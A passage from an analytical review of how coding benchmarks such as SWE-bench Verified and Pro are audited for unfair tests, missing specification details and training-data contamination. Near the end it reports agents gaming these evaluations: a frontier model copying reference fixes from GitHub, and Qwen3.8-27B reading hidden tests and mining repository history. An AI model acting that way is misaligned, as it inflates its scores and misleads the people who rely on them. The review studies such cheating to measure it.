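Requiring both judges to agree removed most of GPT-6.1 Sol's false alarms, but Claude Opus 5.5 alone would have given the same results. The second judge matters more on ordinary tasks. Across Verified as a whole, exactly one judge flagged 87 tasks, while both flagged 117.

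The four false alarms may not be errors. In each, both judges pointed to a specific choice that the tests require and the specification leaves open, such as an exact error message or the shape of an array. Nearly every top submission makes the same choices, but the flags may still be correct answers to the question the judges were given.

A bigger problem is that the validation tasks are clear cases. All three annotators objected to the tests in the first group of faulty tasks, so those faults were easy to see. All three overlooked the faulty tasks still in Verified, so the judges may catch far fewer than 97% of them. The sound tasks are also unusually clear because nearly every strong agent solves them. The judges agreed less on Verified as a whole than on the validation tasks (a Cohen's kappa of 0.61 compared with 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), which suggests that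 ordinary tasks are harder to judge.

### How many tasks the judges flag

The two judges flagged 117 tasks in Verified (23%) and 258 in Pro (35%). The faults in Pro also tend to be more severe, with 45% of the flagged tasks scoring 4, compared with a third in Verified. The Pro figure includes the 75 tasks already known to be faulty, but the rate among the others is still 31%.

These are shares of flagged tasks, not of faulty ones. If p is the true share of faulty tasks, r the share of them that the judges catch and f the share of sound tasks that they wrongly flag, then

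share flagged = r × p + f × (1 − p),

which gives

p = (share flagged − f) / (r − f).

With the measured detection rate of 89% and false-alarm rate of 4%, the true share for Verified is about 23%, the same as the share flagged, because the missed tasks and the false alarms roughly cancel out. If the judges instead wrongly flag 15% of ordinary sound tasks, the most that Aggarwal and Hu were willing to accept, the true share would be only 11%. If they catch only 60% of the subtle faults left in Verified and the false-alarm rate stays at 4%, the true share would be about 35%.

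Aggarwal and Hu had no set of Pro tasks known to be sound, so they could not measure the false-alarm rate for Pro. With the 78% catch rate, the true share of unsound tasks would be 42% if the false-alarm rate were 4%, and 32% if it were 15%.

People have found fewer such faults in Pro. Excluding tests that check too little, OpenAI's two reviews found faults in about a quarter of the tasks, though they may have missed some in the tasks that the automated filter had passed. The STCG judges may also be too strict, since one reasonable alternative is enough for a flag and they can't check the repository for a convention that rules it out.

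Results from coding agents suggest that the flags identify real problems. On average, 31% of the top 30 submissions solved a flagged Verified task, compared with 88% for an unflagged one. The judges had flagged 85% of the tasks that no top submission solved. But they also flag hard tasks more often (58% of those estimated to take more than an hour, compared with 13% of those under 15 minutes), so the low solve rates alone don't show that the failed patches were correct. When Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the flagged tests, though, most of the patches that had failed only the evaluation tests then passed.

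### Does the judge need to see more?

Aggarwal and Hu kept the reference fix from the judges because they worried that the judges would treat it as the only correct solution. To check whether withholding it made the judges less accurate, they ran a version that included the fix on the 138 development tasks. With the fix, the judges caught 65 of the 75 faulty tasks, up from 61, and wrongly flagged three of the 63 sound ones, up from two.

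These differences are too small to mean much. Running the original prompt again changed the verdict on six tasks, and adding the fix changed it on five. The fix had a clearer effect on how often the judges agreed. Their scores differed by at least two points on five tasks, down from ten.

The detailed prompt helped more, but the judges would have met both targets without it. Aggarwal and Hu replaced it with a single paragraph that named the four scores without defining them or listing any steps. The judges still caught 54 of the 75 faulty tasks (72%) and wrongly flagged four sound ones. Most of the loss relative to the detailed prompt came from GPT-6.1 Sol and from tasks in Pro.

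Without the definitions, however, each judge repeated its earlier score on only about two-thirds of the tasks, compared with 90% when the full prompt was rerun. Even with the definitions, it is difficult to distinguish a 3 from a 4. For example, one Django test requires the string `"0-0-0"`, which could be a 3 because it is a specific value, or a 4 because it is a sentinel, a special value that stands for an error. Aggarwal and Hu validated only whether a task gets at least a 3, so the split between mild and severe faults is less reliable than the overall rates.

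They did not test a judge that could search the repository. A judge that can't search it can both flag fair tests and miss unfair ones. For example, it would probably flag the fair test of how the invented Jinja filter `longest` handles an empty list, because the convention behind that test appears only in Jinja's other filters. The unchanged lines in the test patch hint at existing behavior, but they rarely show a convention that spans several files. The judges may also remember the code of well-known projects such as Django, in which case they would be less accurate on private or obscure ones.

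### Checking names, paths and literal values

Ding built an audit for five programming languages that uses static analysis, which examines code without running it, to find and classify every name, file path and literal value that a scored test depends on. On held-out examples, 89.2% of the problems it reported were real (precision), and it found 92.9% of the real problems (recall).

These rates appear to describe individual dependencies, not whole tasks, so they can't be compared directly with the 89% of faulty tasks that the STCG judges caught. A task may have dozens of dependencies, and misclassifying just one could change the task's verdict.

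Ding applied the audit to SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of dependent tasks with 98 graded milestones. In 25 of the milestones, at least one test depends on a name or path that the specification doesn't state and an agent can't infer. When Ding withheld one of these names from the reference code, the affected tests almost always failed to compile.

Ding finds that such gaps are common where the specifications are release notes and rare where people wrote the tasks for their tests. This is plausible for names. Release notes are written to inform users of changes, so their writers have little reason to mention an internal module, while someone writing a task for a particular test can copy the names that the test uses.

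Screening seems to work less well for other faults. People had screened Verified too, but the STCG judges flagged 23% of it, mostly for tests that accept only one of several valid visible behaviors.

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) uses a simpler rule, called DefUse, to choose which names a benchmark should reveal to agents. The rule selects a name if the reference fix introduces it and the new tests use it, or if the tests introduce it and the fix uses it. The function `get_annotation` qualifies because the fix defines it and the test imports it. A helper that appears only in the fix doesn't qualify, since an agent could call it anything without failing a test.

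DefUse found at least one such name in 66 of 131 Pro tasks. This share may not hold for all of Pro, because the sample contains only tasks in which two other methods for selecting names had found something to reveal. Some of the 66 tasks may also be adequately specified, because DefUse doesn't check whether the specification already gives the name, as Pro's interface notes often do. DefUse is better at listing names to check than at deciding whether a task is underspecified, and unlike the STCG judges, it needs the reference fix.

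### Other automated auditors

Oliva and colleagues designed SPICE, a labeler, to reproduce OpenAI's 2024 ratings. It combines the results of several passes by a language model, and to rate the tests it also reads the reference fix and a map of the repository. Aggarwal and Hu report that it matched the annotators' majority label on 87.3% of 110 tasks for issue clarity, but on only 68.5% for the tests. Because it uses OpenAI's scale, its label doesn't distinguish tests that are too narrow from those that are too broad.

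*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* tested SPICE independently and compared it with ExLabel, the paper's own system. ExLabel rates tasks that people have already labeled, compares its ratings with their labels, and writes down general lessons, for example that tests of error messages should accept different wording. When it rates a new task, it retrieves the three most relevant lessons.

The table shows how well each method identified unfair tests in 165 recent Python tasks on which all three of OpenAI's annotators agreed. Every method used GPT-5.6 Luna. The counts are calculated from the published accuracy scores.

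| Method | Unfair tests caught (of 56) | Fair tests wrongly flagged (of 109) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Code, with repository access | 11 | 5 |
| Codex, with repository access | 17 | 5 |
| SPICE | 50 | 26 |
| ExLabel | 52 | 23 |

The plain prompt missed nearly everything, whereas Aggarwal and Hu's one-paragraph prompt caught 72% of the faulty tasks. They used stronger models, but the wording probably mattered too. Their prompt asked whether the tests would reject a correct fix that differed from the original, while the plain prompt asked about "test coverage", a term usually associated with tests that check too little. In the Django task about deprecating `length_is`, for example, a model without ExLabel's lessons accepted the test even though the test required an exact warning. The model flagged the test when given a lesson about unrequested implementation details.

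The two coding agents missed most of the unfair tests even though they could explore the repository. Repository access might help a judge that is given a specific fault to look for, but it doesn't seem to be enough by itself.

SPICE and ExLabel each wrongly flagged more than a fifth of the fair tests, compared with 4% for the STCG judges. Part of the gap may come from Aggarwal and Hu's choice of sound tasks, which nearly every agent had solved. Results also depend heavily on the choice of model. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, SPICE caught only 15 of the 56 unfair tests. Both systems were also much less accurate outside Python. ExLabel's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 76 in Python to about 37 in seven other languages, partly because unfair tests are rarer there, so false alarms lower precision more.

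PAIChecker, the system by Wang and colleagues, uses evidence that the STCG judges aren't given. One of its agents compares the issue with its later discussion, another compares it with the pull request, and a third searches GitHub for related changes. A coordinator and a code checker can then remove labels that the evidence doesn't support. This evidence lets PAIChecker find cases in which the maintainers changed the request after the user opened the issue. Such cases might look sound to someone reading only the issue and the tests.

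With the best models, PAIChecker correctly decided whether the issue and the pull request matched for 92.1% of the tasks in SWE-Gym and 91.7% in SWE-bench Multilingual. Calling every task a match would have been right for 56% and 76%, respectively. With Qwen-3.5 Plus, a weaker model for this purpose, PAIChecker missed 37% of the mismatches in SWE-Gym. Even if it made no errors, it would miss some underspecified tasks, because the patterns it checks for don't cover missing function names such as `get_annotation`.

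Auto Benchmark Audit has a much wider scope. According to Aggarwal and Hu, the agent has audited 168 benchmarks, rating each task's instructions, environment and evaluation. Tests that reject valid alternatives are one of several evaluation faults it reports, so its overall count of faulty tasks wouldn't measure how often tests reject correct fixes.

An auditor can also flag a defective task for the wrong reason. Task Verification Bench checks whether auditors identify specific defects that benchmark maintainers have acknowledged. Aggarwal and Hu cite its finding that counting every flagged task as a success can overstate an auditor's recall by up to 54 percentage points.

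STCG's own validation counts a faulty task as caught if both judges give it at least a 3, even if they object to different assertions and neither is the one that the human audit found. This probably inflates the judges' results less than it would those of an auditor that flags everything, because the judges rarely flag sound tasks. But faulty tasks often have longer fixes and more tests, which gives the judges more chances to object to something harmless.

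Some faults are hard to see until someone tries the task. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole codebases from scratch, combines reading the specification and tests with trial runs, as Scale AI's auditors did when they repaired Pro. A reviewing agent without access to the reference code first checks that every tested behavior is in the specification or follows from a standard convention. Coding agents then attempt the task, and reviewers examine the failed tests for defects that the first check missed.

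## When an agent fails, how can missing skill be told from missing information?

An auditor's flag means the hidden tests would reject some correct patch. It doesn't show that the agent's patch was correct, since agents also write wrong patches for badly specified tasks.

To pass a task with an unstated requirement, an agent has to write a correct fix, and the fix has to match the detail that the task leaves out. If wrong patches never pass, then

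pass rate = s × m,

where s is the chance of a correct fix and m is the chance that a correct fix matches the unstated detail.

Suppose a skilled agent solves the problem with probability s = 0.9 but guesses the unstated detail correctly with probability m = 0.1, while a lucky agent has s = 0.1 and m = 0.9. Both pass 9% of the time, and rerunning them under the same conditions would only measure that 9% more precisely. If the task stated the detail, m would rise to nearly 1 for both, so the skilled agent would pass about 90% of the time and the lucky one about 10%.

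Dividing the old pass rate by the new one estimates m as 9/90 = 0.1 for the skilled agent and 9/10 = 0.9 for the lucky one. The estimate is right only if the change affects only m. This is hard to arrange, because an added sentence can also help an agent write the fix, and a loosened test can let wrong patches through.

A task can be fair even when m is low. If an agent writes the invented Jinja filter `longest` so that it raises an error for an empty list, the agent has missed an unstated detail that it could have found in the existing filters. In this case, m partly measures skill. An experiment can show that an agent failed because it missed a detail, but someone still has to judge whether a competent developer could have inferred that detail.

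### Loosening the test and regrading the patch

The simplest thing to change is the test, because the same patch can then be graded again. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for less widely used programming languages, gives a small example. Three patches by Claude Opus met a task's stated requirement but failed because they didn't normalize a value the way the reference fix does. When the benchmark's builders removed this constraint from the tests, the same three patches passed.

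Aggarwal and Hu did this on a larger scale with SWE-bench Verified. From the top 30 submissions, they took the failed patches on the 117 tasks that both of their judges had flagged. They kept the patches that failed at least one evaluation test but no regression test, since a patch that breaks existing behavior has another problem. This left 2,186 patches on 108 tasks.

Claude Opus 5.5 then loosened the tests. It received the specification, the reference fix and the judges' objections, but not the agents' patches, so it couldn't tailor the tests to them. It could also decline if it thought the tests were fair. Its edits had to meet three conditions:

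- At least one evaluation test still failed on the unrepaired code.
- The reference fix passed every test.
- Patches that had solved the original task still solved it.

Claude declined 15 tasks and produced valid tests for the other 93, changing a median of 11 lines. Of the 2,186 patches, 1,331 (61%) then passed.

In one of these tasks, django-12308, Django's admin site displays a read-only JSON field as a Python dictionary instead of valid JSON. The issue suggests calling the field's `prepare_value` method. The original tests also include a dictionary with a tuple as a key, which can't be stored as JSON. A patch that follows the suggestion crashes on this case. After Claude removed it, all 20 regraded patches passed.

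The published counts allow a rough estimate of s and m for the flagged tasks. Thirty submissions attempting 117 tasks make 3,510 attempts, of which 2,434 failed and 1,076 passed. If the 1,331 rescued patches are all correct, and the other failed patches are all wrong, then

s = (1,076 + 1,331) / 3,510 ≈ 69%

m = 1,076 / 2,407 ≈ 45%.

On this reading, the agents solved about two-thirds of the flagged tasks and lost more than half of the credit to unstated details. Even 69% is well below the 88% they scored on unflagged tasks, so missing skill also explains some of the failures.

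### How many patches pass only because the test is weaker?

Loosening a fair test also lets more patches pass. To measure this effect, Aggarwal and Hu repeated the procedure as a control on 417 failed patches from 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. They told Claude that the tests were fine but that it had to loosen one requirement anyway, and 120 of the patches (29%) then passed.

Five tasks account for 96 of the 120 rescued patches. Aggarwal and Hu read a few of the rescued patches for each of the five. In four of the tasks, the patches they read fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the removed requirement had covered. Most of these passes therefore seem to come from weakening a fair test. On the other 74 tasks, only 8% of the patches passed.

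The forced control used different instructions from the main experiment, so Aggarwal and Hu also ran both groups of tasks with a single prompt. This prompt left out the judges' objections and allowed Claude to decline. Claude declined all 79 unflagged tasks, so none of their patches passed. It loosened the tests for 82 of the 108 flagged tasks, and 49% of the patches on flagged tasks passed.

The contrast between 49% and 0% is less impressive than it looks. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two judges that had flagged the tasks, so when it left the unflagged ones unloosened, it was partly repeating its earlier judgment. Aggarwal and Hu had also excluded the 87 tasks that only one judge flagged, which left only clear cases, where the judges agreed.

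Difficulty is a less likely explanation for the gap. Among tasks that none of the top 30 submissions had solved, 545 of 745 regraded patches on flagged tasks passed the loosened tests, compared with none of the 30 patches in the forced control.

If every rescued patch on a flagged task counted as a solution, each submission would gain 33 to 60 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and 28 of the 30 submissions would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu call these gains an upper bound because a patch can pass the loosened tests and still be wrong in the part those tests no longer check. In pylint-4661, the issue is a request to move pylint's data to a standard folder, but the loosened test would accept even `/tmp/pylint`.

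A crude correction assumes that 29% of the patches on flagged tasks would have passed just because the tests were weaker. The average gain would then fall from about 44 tasks to about 23. This probably corrects too much, since the control forced Claude to loosen tests it would otherwise have left alone. The upper bound isn't strict either, because any correct patches on the 15 tasks Claude declined still count as failures.

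The s × m model leaves out patches that are wrong but pass. If w is the chance that a wrong patch passes, the full formula is

pass rate = s × m + (1 − s) × w.

Suppose someone loosens the tests so that they accept all of the lucky agent's correct fixes but also 30% of its wrong ones. The agent's pass rate rises from 9% to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 37%. This increase would make it look as if the agent had lacked information, although nearly three-quarters of its passing patches are wrong.

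Many tests are too weak even before anyone loosens them. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a task on NodeBB, a forum program, that should let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. The UTBoost and SWE-ABS projects look for such gaps and add tests to existing benchmarks. UTBoost uses a language model to write the tests. SWE-ABS adds tests for code that the original ones don't reach, then generates plausible but wrong patches and writes tests that reject them. According to Aggarwal and Hu, the SWE-ABS tests reject about 20% of the patches by the top 30 submissions that Verified's own tests had accepted. New tests can also be too strict, so *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) deletes any that reject a patch unless two different models have both judged the patch incorrect. The remaining tests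 catch only 264 of the 484 wrong patches that had passed.

### Taking the name out of the reference fix

Another option is to keep the tests as they are and change the reference fix, which is known to pass. If someone renames `get_annotation` throughout the reference fix for pylint-4551, the code still draws correct diagrams, but the tests fail only because they can't import the helper under its old name.

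If renaming a function makes the tests fail, the tests depend on its name. This doesn't prove that an agent's own patch was otherwise correct. It also doesn't show whether the agent could have known the name, because the tests would fail even if the specification stated it.

Agents often miss names they were given. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents develop a feature over several stages, 44.1% of the names missing from the agents' code were in the current stage's specification and another 30.5% were in an earlier stage's. A separate check of 60 stages looked at the first expectation that the agent's code failed to meet. The specifications stated it in 34 cases and implied it in 12, and it followed from the starting repository in the other 14, so by this account none of the 60 failures came from missing information.

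Comparing failure rates between groups of tasks has a different weakness. Suppose, to take invented figures, that agents fail 80% of the tasks whose tests depend on a hidden name and 50% of the others. If the agents were equally likely to write a correct fix in both groups, and the second group had no hidden details, m would be

20 / 50 = 40%.

In practice, they probably wouldn't be equally likely to. A larger change introduces more new names and is also harder to write, so s is probably lower where names are hidden. In that case m is higher than 40%, and missing names account for less of the gap.

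### Stating the detail and running the agent again

Adding the missing detail to the specification is closest to what the s × m model describes. Aggarwal and Hu leave this for future work, but *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* measures the effect of doing so for hidden names on 68 SWE-Bench Pro tasks.

Three models attempted each task without hints, with the names alone, and with a short declaration of each name. In a task that adds language detection to Ansible, a tool for managing servers, the declaration gives the function's name, file and signature, `get_best_parsable_locale(module, preferences=None)`, but doesn't describe what the function does. The last column divides the pass rate without hints by the pass rate with the declaration.

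| Model | No hints | Names only | Declaration | Estimate of m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.3% | 22.1% | 29.4% | 35% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2.9% | 10.3% | 14.7% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.9% | 54.4% | 73.5% | 76% |

All three models did better with the declarations, so some of their failures were due to missing information. But DeepSeek and MiniMax still failed most of the tasks, either because they lacked the skill or because they were missing something other than a name. The estimates are rough because each model tried each task only once per condition, and MiniMax's estimate is based on only two tasks it solved without hints.

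Some of the gain may also come from a higher s. In a separate comparison on 131 tasks, the models received two kinds of hint. One listed only new names that the fix and the tests share. The other, which had three broader versions, also listed names that aren't shared. These extra names shouldn't cause false negatives, so stating them shouldn't affect m, but they can still show the agent how the developers organized their solution.

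| Model | No hints | Shared names | Broader lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 11 solved | 17 | 26–29 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 8 | 20 | 21–29 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77 | 91 | 92–95 |

GPT-5.6 Luna gained 14 tasks from the shared names and at most 4 more from names that the tests don't require, as expected if it could already write the fixes and lacked only the names. DeepSeek gained 6 from the shared names and another 9 to 12 from the others, so a good part of its improvement probably came from help with the solution.

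Describing what each function does gives away more. When Claude Haiku 4.5, which had seen the reference fix, added descriptions to the declarations, DeepSeek's pass rate on the 68 tasks rose from 29.4% to 72.1%. For the Ansible function, the full hint names the shell command to run, the languages to prefer and the exception to raise. An agent that passes with this hint has shown that it can follow directions, but not that it could have written the fix without them.

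The hints' format may have mattered as much as their content. In another of the paper's comparisons, hints with the same kinds of information in a different format left DeepSeek at 27.9%. Khatib, Mathews and colleagues (2026) found in *What Makes a Good Bug Report for an AI Agent?* that flattening lists or removing section headings could lower solve rates even when no content was lost. So when someone adds a detail and reruns the agent, the two versions of the task should otherwise look the same.

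The reverse experiment removes information from a task. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) does this for all 500 Verified tasks by replacing each issue with a summary. Khatib and colleagues removed different parts of SWE-Bench Pro's problem statements and found that both models they tested relied on the expected behavior and on clues about where in the code to look. Of these, only the expected behavior describes what a fix must do. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) likewise found that agents succeeded less often without an issue's suggested fixes, and least often when clues to the location were missing too. A drop in the pass rate can therefore mean that the agent lost help it didn't strictly need.

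Sometimes a benchmark is meant to measure whether agents can find the missing information. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), agents have to discover a bug in interactive software and then fix it. Five agents passed 35.0 to 51.5% of the tasks on their own, and 96.0 to 96.5% when a prompt described the bug and the expected behavior. Dividing the first pass rate by the second would put m between 36% and 54%, but these tasks aren't underspecified, because an agent can find the bug by using the program.

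Text added to a task description can also reveal too little, because its writer already knows the answer. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* checked for this in some of its repaired SWE-Gym tasks by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt them with the new text but without seeing the tests. It dropped two tasks because an attempt still failed an assertion that the repair should have covered.

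*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that added requirements change the task, and recommends reporting where they came from and when they were added. If an agent passes only with the added requirements, that supports the claim that it originally failed because information was missing, but the pass is a result on the clarified task rather than on the original benchmark.

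### Diagnosing a failure from the agent's record

Often there is only one failed attempt and no budget for more. The record of that attempt, which lists the files the agent read, the commands it ran and some of its reasoning, may show where the attempt went wrong. In the audit that preceded SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues had a language model read each record along with the patch, the test log and the tests, and decide whether the failure was due to the agent or the task.

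*SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) makes a finer distinction by assigning failures to the earliest stage at which the agent went wrong: understanding the requirements, planning or writing the code. Its benchmark has 163 tasks from 31 Python and Java projects. Each task comes with a reference plan and an average of 4.5 clarifications, which are questions and answers about requirements that the issue leaves implicit. GPT-5.6 Sol identifies the stage by comparing the record of each failed run with these references. Some failures, such as timeouts, fall outside the three stages.

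Three coding agents, each run with six models and twice per task, solved 31.5% of the tasks on average. Misunderstood requirements were the largest cause of failure for most agent-model combinations. Failures from misunderstood requirements made up 24.5 to 46.0% of all runs, whether solved or not, compared with 7.4 to 37.4% for coding errors and 5.5 to 17.8% for planning errors.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's results in two programs resemble those of the skilled and the lucky agent. It solved 40.5% of the tasks in Codex and 39.3% in Claude Code. But the judge attributed failure to requirements in 26.4% of the Codex runs and 40.5% of the Claude Code runs, and to coding in 23.9% and 7.4%. Since the model was the same, either the two programs led it to work differently, or their records led the judge to classify the same mistakes differently.

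Blaming each failure on the earliest stage that went wrong biases the count toward requirement failures. If an agent overlooks a requirement and also writes a bug that would have failed the tests anyway, the run counts only as a requirement failure, even though supplying the requirement wouldn't have made it pass.

A more serious problem is that language-model agents wrote the clarifications using the merged pull request as well as the issue and the repository. Another agent checked that the evidence supported each answer and that the answer didn't leak implementation details, and two authors reviewed each answer. But the evidence included the developers' patch, so an answer could pass these checks even if nobody could have worked it out from the issue and the repository.

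Zhou and colleagues' example is probably fair. OpenRefine, a program for cleaning up data, strips spaces from the ends of values in tab-separated files even when the user has turned trimming off. The reference requires the fix to leave comma-separated files unchanged. A developer could infer this, because the report is only about tab-separated files and there is no reason to change anything else.

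Other clarifications may be less fair. One of the six categories covers code structure and naming conventions. An agent can learn a convention from the repository, but not a name that the developers made up in the pull request. The records covered about half of the points in this category (42.0% for Codex and 54.2% for Claude Code), and the figures don't show how many were conventions and how many were made-up names.

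The 24.5 to 46.0% therefore probably mixes missing skill with missing information. Zhou and colleagues conclude that agents need to get better at recovering implicit requirements, but this follows only for requirements that can be inferred. To separate missing skill from missing information, they could give the issue and the repository to developers who haven't seen the fix, and keep only the clarifications that these developers reach.

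The judge agreed with people on 46 of 50 failed runs, which is good, though with a sample this small the true rate could be from about 81% to 97%. But agreement about the stage at which a run departed from the references doesn't show that an agent could have known what the references contain.

Agents also respond differently to missing information. Khatib and colleagues found that when they removed parts of the problem statement, Qwen searched more widely and sometimes used up its allowed turns, while Gemma settled early on a plausible reading and wrote a patch for it. Someone reading only the records might attribute Qwen's failure to poor planning and Gemma's to carelessness, although both agents lacked the same information.

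An agent's own account of a failure is weak evidence as well. In *FeatureArc*, 367 stages ended with the agent's own tests failing, and in 321 of them the agent blamed something unrelated or an older problem. Even when the agent's own tests passed, that was only a weak sign that the code would pass the hidden ones.

### Checking a single failure

For a single failed task, it makes sense to start with the checks that need no new runs. For example, an agent's patch might fail the pylint task from OpenAI's audit. The issue asks for type hints in the diagrams that `pyreverse` draws, and the tests import a helper called `get_annotation`.

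1. **Read the test log and run the reference fix.** If the reference fix fails too, the fault lies in the grading setup. If it passes, the log shows what stopped the agent's patch, which here is an ImportError that fails every test in the file. The same error occurred before the fix, so even tests of older behavior in that file count as evaluation tests. In other tasks, a failed regression test usually means that the patch broke something. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* found exceptions in three tasks, where regression tests still require the old behavior.

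2. **Look for the detail in everything the agent could read.** If the name were in the issue, or if similar helpers in the repository pointed to it, the agent should have used it. Neither is true of `get_annotation`, so the test is unfair, but the patch may still be wrong.

3. **Run the patch on the reported problem.** The next step is to draw the diagram for the issue's example and see whether the type appears. The user asked only for "something like" `a : String`, so this check should accept `a : str` too. It should also cover a few related cases, such as an argument with no default value and a class with no type hints at all. If the types are missing, the agent failed for lack of skill, even though the tests would have rejected a correct patch as well.

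4. **Remove the obstacle and regrade.** If the agent wrote the same helper under the name `read_type_hint`, one added line can make it available as `get_annotation`. If every test then passes, the name was the only obstacle. If the agent extended existing code and wrote no such helper, there is nothing to rename, and the tests that call the helper have to check the finished diagram instead. The new tests should still fail on the original code, and they should reject a few deliberately wrong patches, such as one that labels every argument a string.

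5. **Rerun the agent with and without the name.** This is the most expensive check, and it is worth doing mainly when the original patch is lost or the earlier results are unclear. The added text should give the helper's name, file and signature, but not explain how to read a type hint. One run of each kind proves little. With ten of each, a rise from no passes to five would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, whereas a rise from none to three would happen about one time in five.

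## What does passing such a task show, and what does training on it reward?

A pass on an underspecified task is as hard to interpret as a failure. The agent matched a detail that the task left out, but it may have done so by guessing, by finding a hint in the repository, or by remembering the original fix from its training data. Remembering the fix is the least useful of these outside the benchmark, because a new bug has no existing fix to remember.

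How strongly a pass points to memory depends on how hard the detail is to guess. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an agent remembers a task's fix, and that the agent would write working code either way. If an agent without the memory would hit on the unstated name only 5% of the time, a pass raises the chance that this one remembers it to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 83%.

If 90% of agents would choose the name anyway, the same calculation gives 22%, barely more than before. A pass is therefore most suspicious when the test unfairly requires a name that few agents would otherwise choose.

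### What GPT-5.2 remembered

OpenAI first saw signs of contamination in its own models, for example when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. That number alone isn't enough to show contamination. If all 31 are among the 82 Verified tasks that OpenAI's reviewers found faulty, GPT-5.2 solved 38% of those. By comparison, the top 30 submissions solved 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's judges had flagged, and at least some of those passes were probably good guesses.

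GPT-5.2's reasoning on django-14725 is better evidence. It recalled an `edit_only` parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and noted that the repository was a development version of 4.1, so the code might predate the parameter. Django did introduce it in 4.1. The ticket hints at the name, but nothing in it indicates even roughly which release would include the parameter. OpenAI published the reasoning for only this one of the 31 tasks, so it is unclear how many of the others GPT-5.2 solved the same way.

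### The contamination probe

To find out how common such memories are, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's ID, description, reference fix and tests, and 15 turns to draw out details. GPT-5 could change its approach after each answer, for instance by rewording the prompt or supplying the first words of the model's reply. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each answer contained. When the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away.

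All three models reproduced details of at least one task. Given only the ID of a Django task, Gemini produced the new pattern for checking user names, and Claude quoted a code comment from an astropy fix word for word.

OpenAI's example for GPT-5.2 is weaker than it looks. The prompt included part of the task description, which stated that Django shouldn't query the database when `username` is `None`. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 answered with the exact reference fix. GPT-5.2 did give the exact condition, which also covers a missing password, but it put the check in the wrong place. It put the check before the code that looks for the user name under another field, such as an email address, which would block anyone who logs in that way. The developers put theirs after that code. GPT-5.2 had labeled its answer approximate, and a patch copied from this memory could well have failed the tests.

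The probe shows what a model can reproduce when another model presses it for details, not what it uses while solving a task. OpenAI concludes that models are more likely to succeed on tasks they have seen in training, but it didn't publish a comparison of success rates or the number of tasks with strong contamination. It also left out reasoning models, the ones whose scores people usually compare. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same probe found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model produced a complete reference fix word for word.

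Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview examines the submitted patches instead. A Claude model estimates the probability that each patch was memorized by looking for copied code and distinctive comments, discounting any overlap that a competent developer would produce anyway. If any model's patch is flagged, Anthropic removes that problem from every model's score. This tests more directly whether memory helped, but it could easily miss a case like `edit_only`, where the agent needs to remember one name and can write the rest itself.

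Excluding flagged problems is informative only if readers can see how it changes the scores. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, a post on a personal website, quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Opus 4.7 kept its lead over Opus 4.6 without the flagged problems. The post criticizes Anthropic for still reporting the full score of 64.3% and not identifying those problems.

### More passes than SWE-Bench Pro should allow

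If broken tasks were impossible to pass, no agent could score much above 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. But the top score that OpenAI cites is 80.3%, which Leodex, a news site, attributes to Claude Fable 5. At that score, the model passed 587 of the 731 tasks and failed 144. Even if every failure was on a broken task, the model must have passed the remaining broken tasks.

| | OpenAI's agents and researcher | OpenAI's engineers |
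|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Fewest the model can have passed | 56 | 105 |
| Broken tasks without low-coverage ones | about 170 | about 180 |
| Fewest the model can have passed | about 26 | about 36 |

Passes on the low-coverage tasks are easy to explain because their tests accept incomplete fixes. That leaves at least 26 to 36 passes on tasks whose tests or instructions should have kept a correct patch from passing. The number is probably higher, since the model is unlikely to have solved every other task. If it failed 5% of those other tasks, it passed 54 to 64 of the broken ones, or about a third.

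A third is close to the 31% that the top submissions to Verified scored on flagged tasks, so ordinary guessing and inference might account for most of it. Agents can still pass some "broken" tasks by chance. For example, a test that accepts only one of two sensible return values passes half of the agents that choose between them at random. The audits may also have labeled some fair tasks as broken.

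Some agents didn't need to guess because they could look up the answer. Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied reference fixes from GitHub on 351 of the Pro tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved only 237 of them. They also report that when SWE-Bench Pro Verified blocked leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes.

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same behavior in a smaller test. In 60 attempts at Pro tasks, Qwen3.8-27B cheated 19 times, mostly by finding the fix in the repository's history. In 13 attempts it read the hidden tests, which reveal any name or message the task leaves unstated. Removing the history and cutting off the network lowered the number of solved attempts from 39 to 30. Solved attempts fell by only 9, compared with 19 cheating attempts, so the model could probably have solved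 about half of those tasks honestly. OpenAI doesn't describe the conditions behind the 80.3%, so it is unclear how much of that score came from lookups.

Matching the hidden detail also doesn't show that the rest of the patch is right, because a test that is too strict about a function's name can still be too lenient about what the function does. When Yao and colleagues tested patches by GPT-5.6 Sol that had passed SWE-Bench Pro, 29.2% violated something the task required, compared with 7.6% on SWE-Bench Verified.

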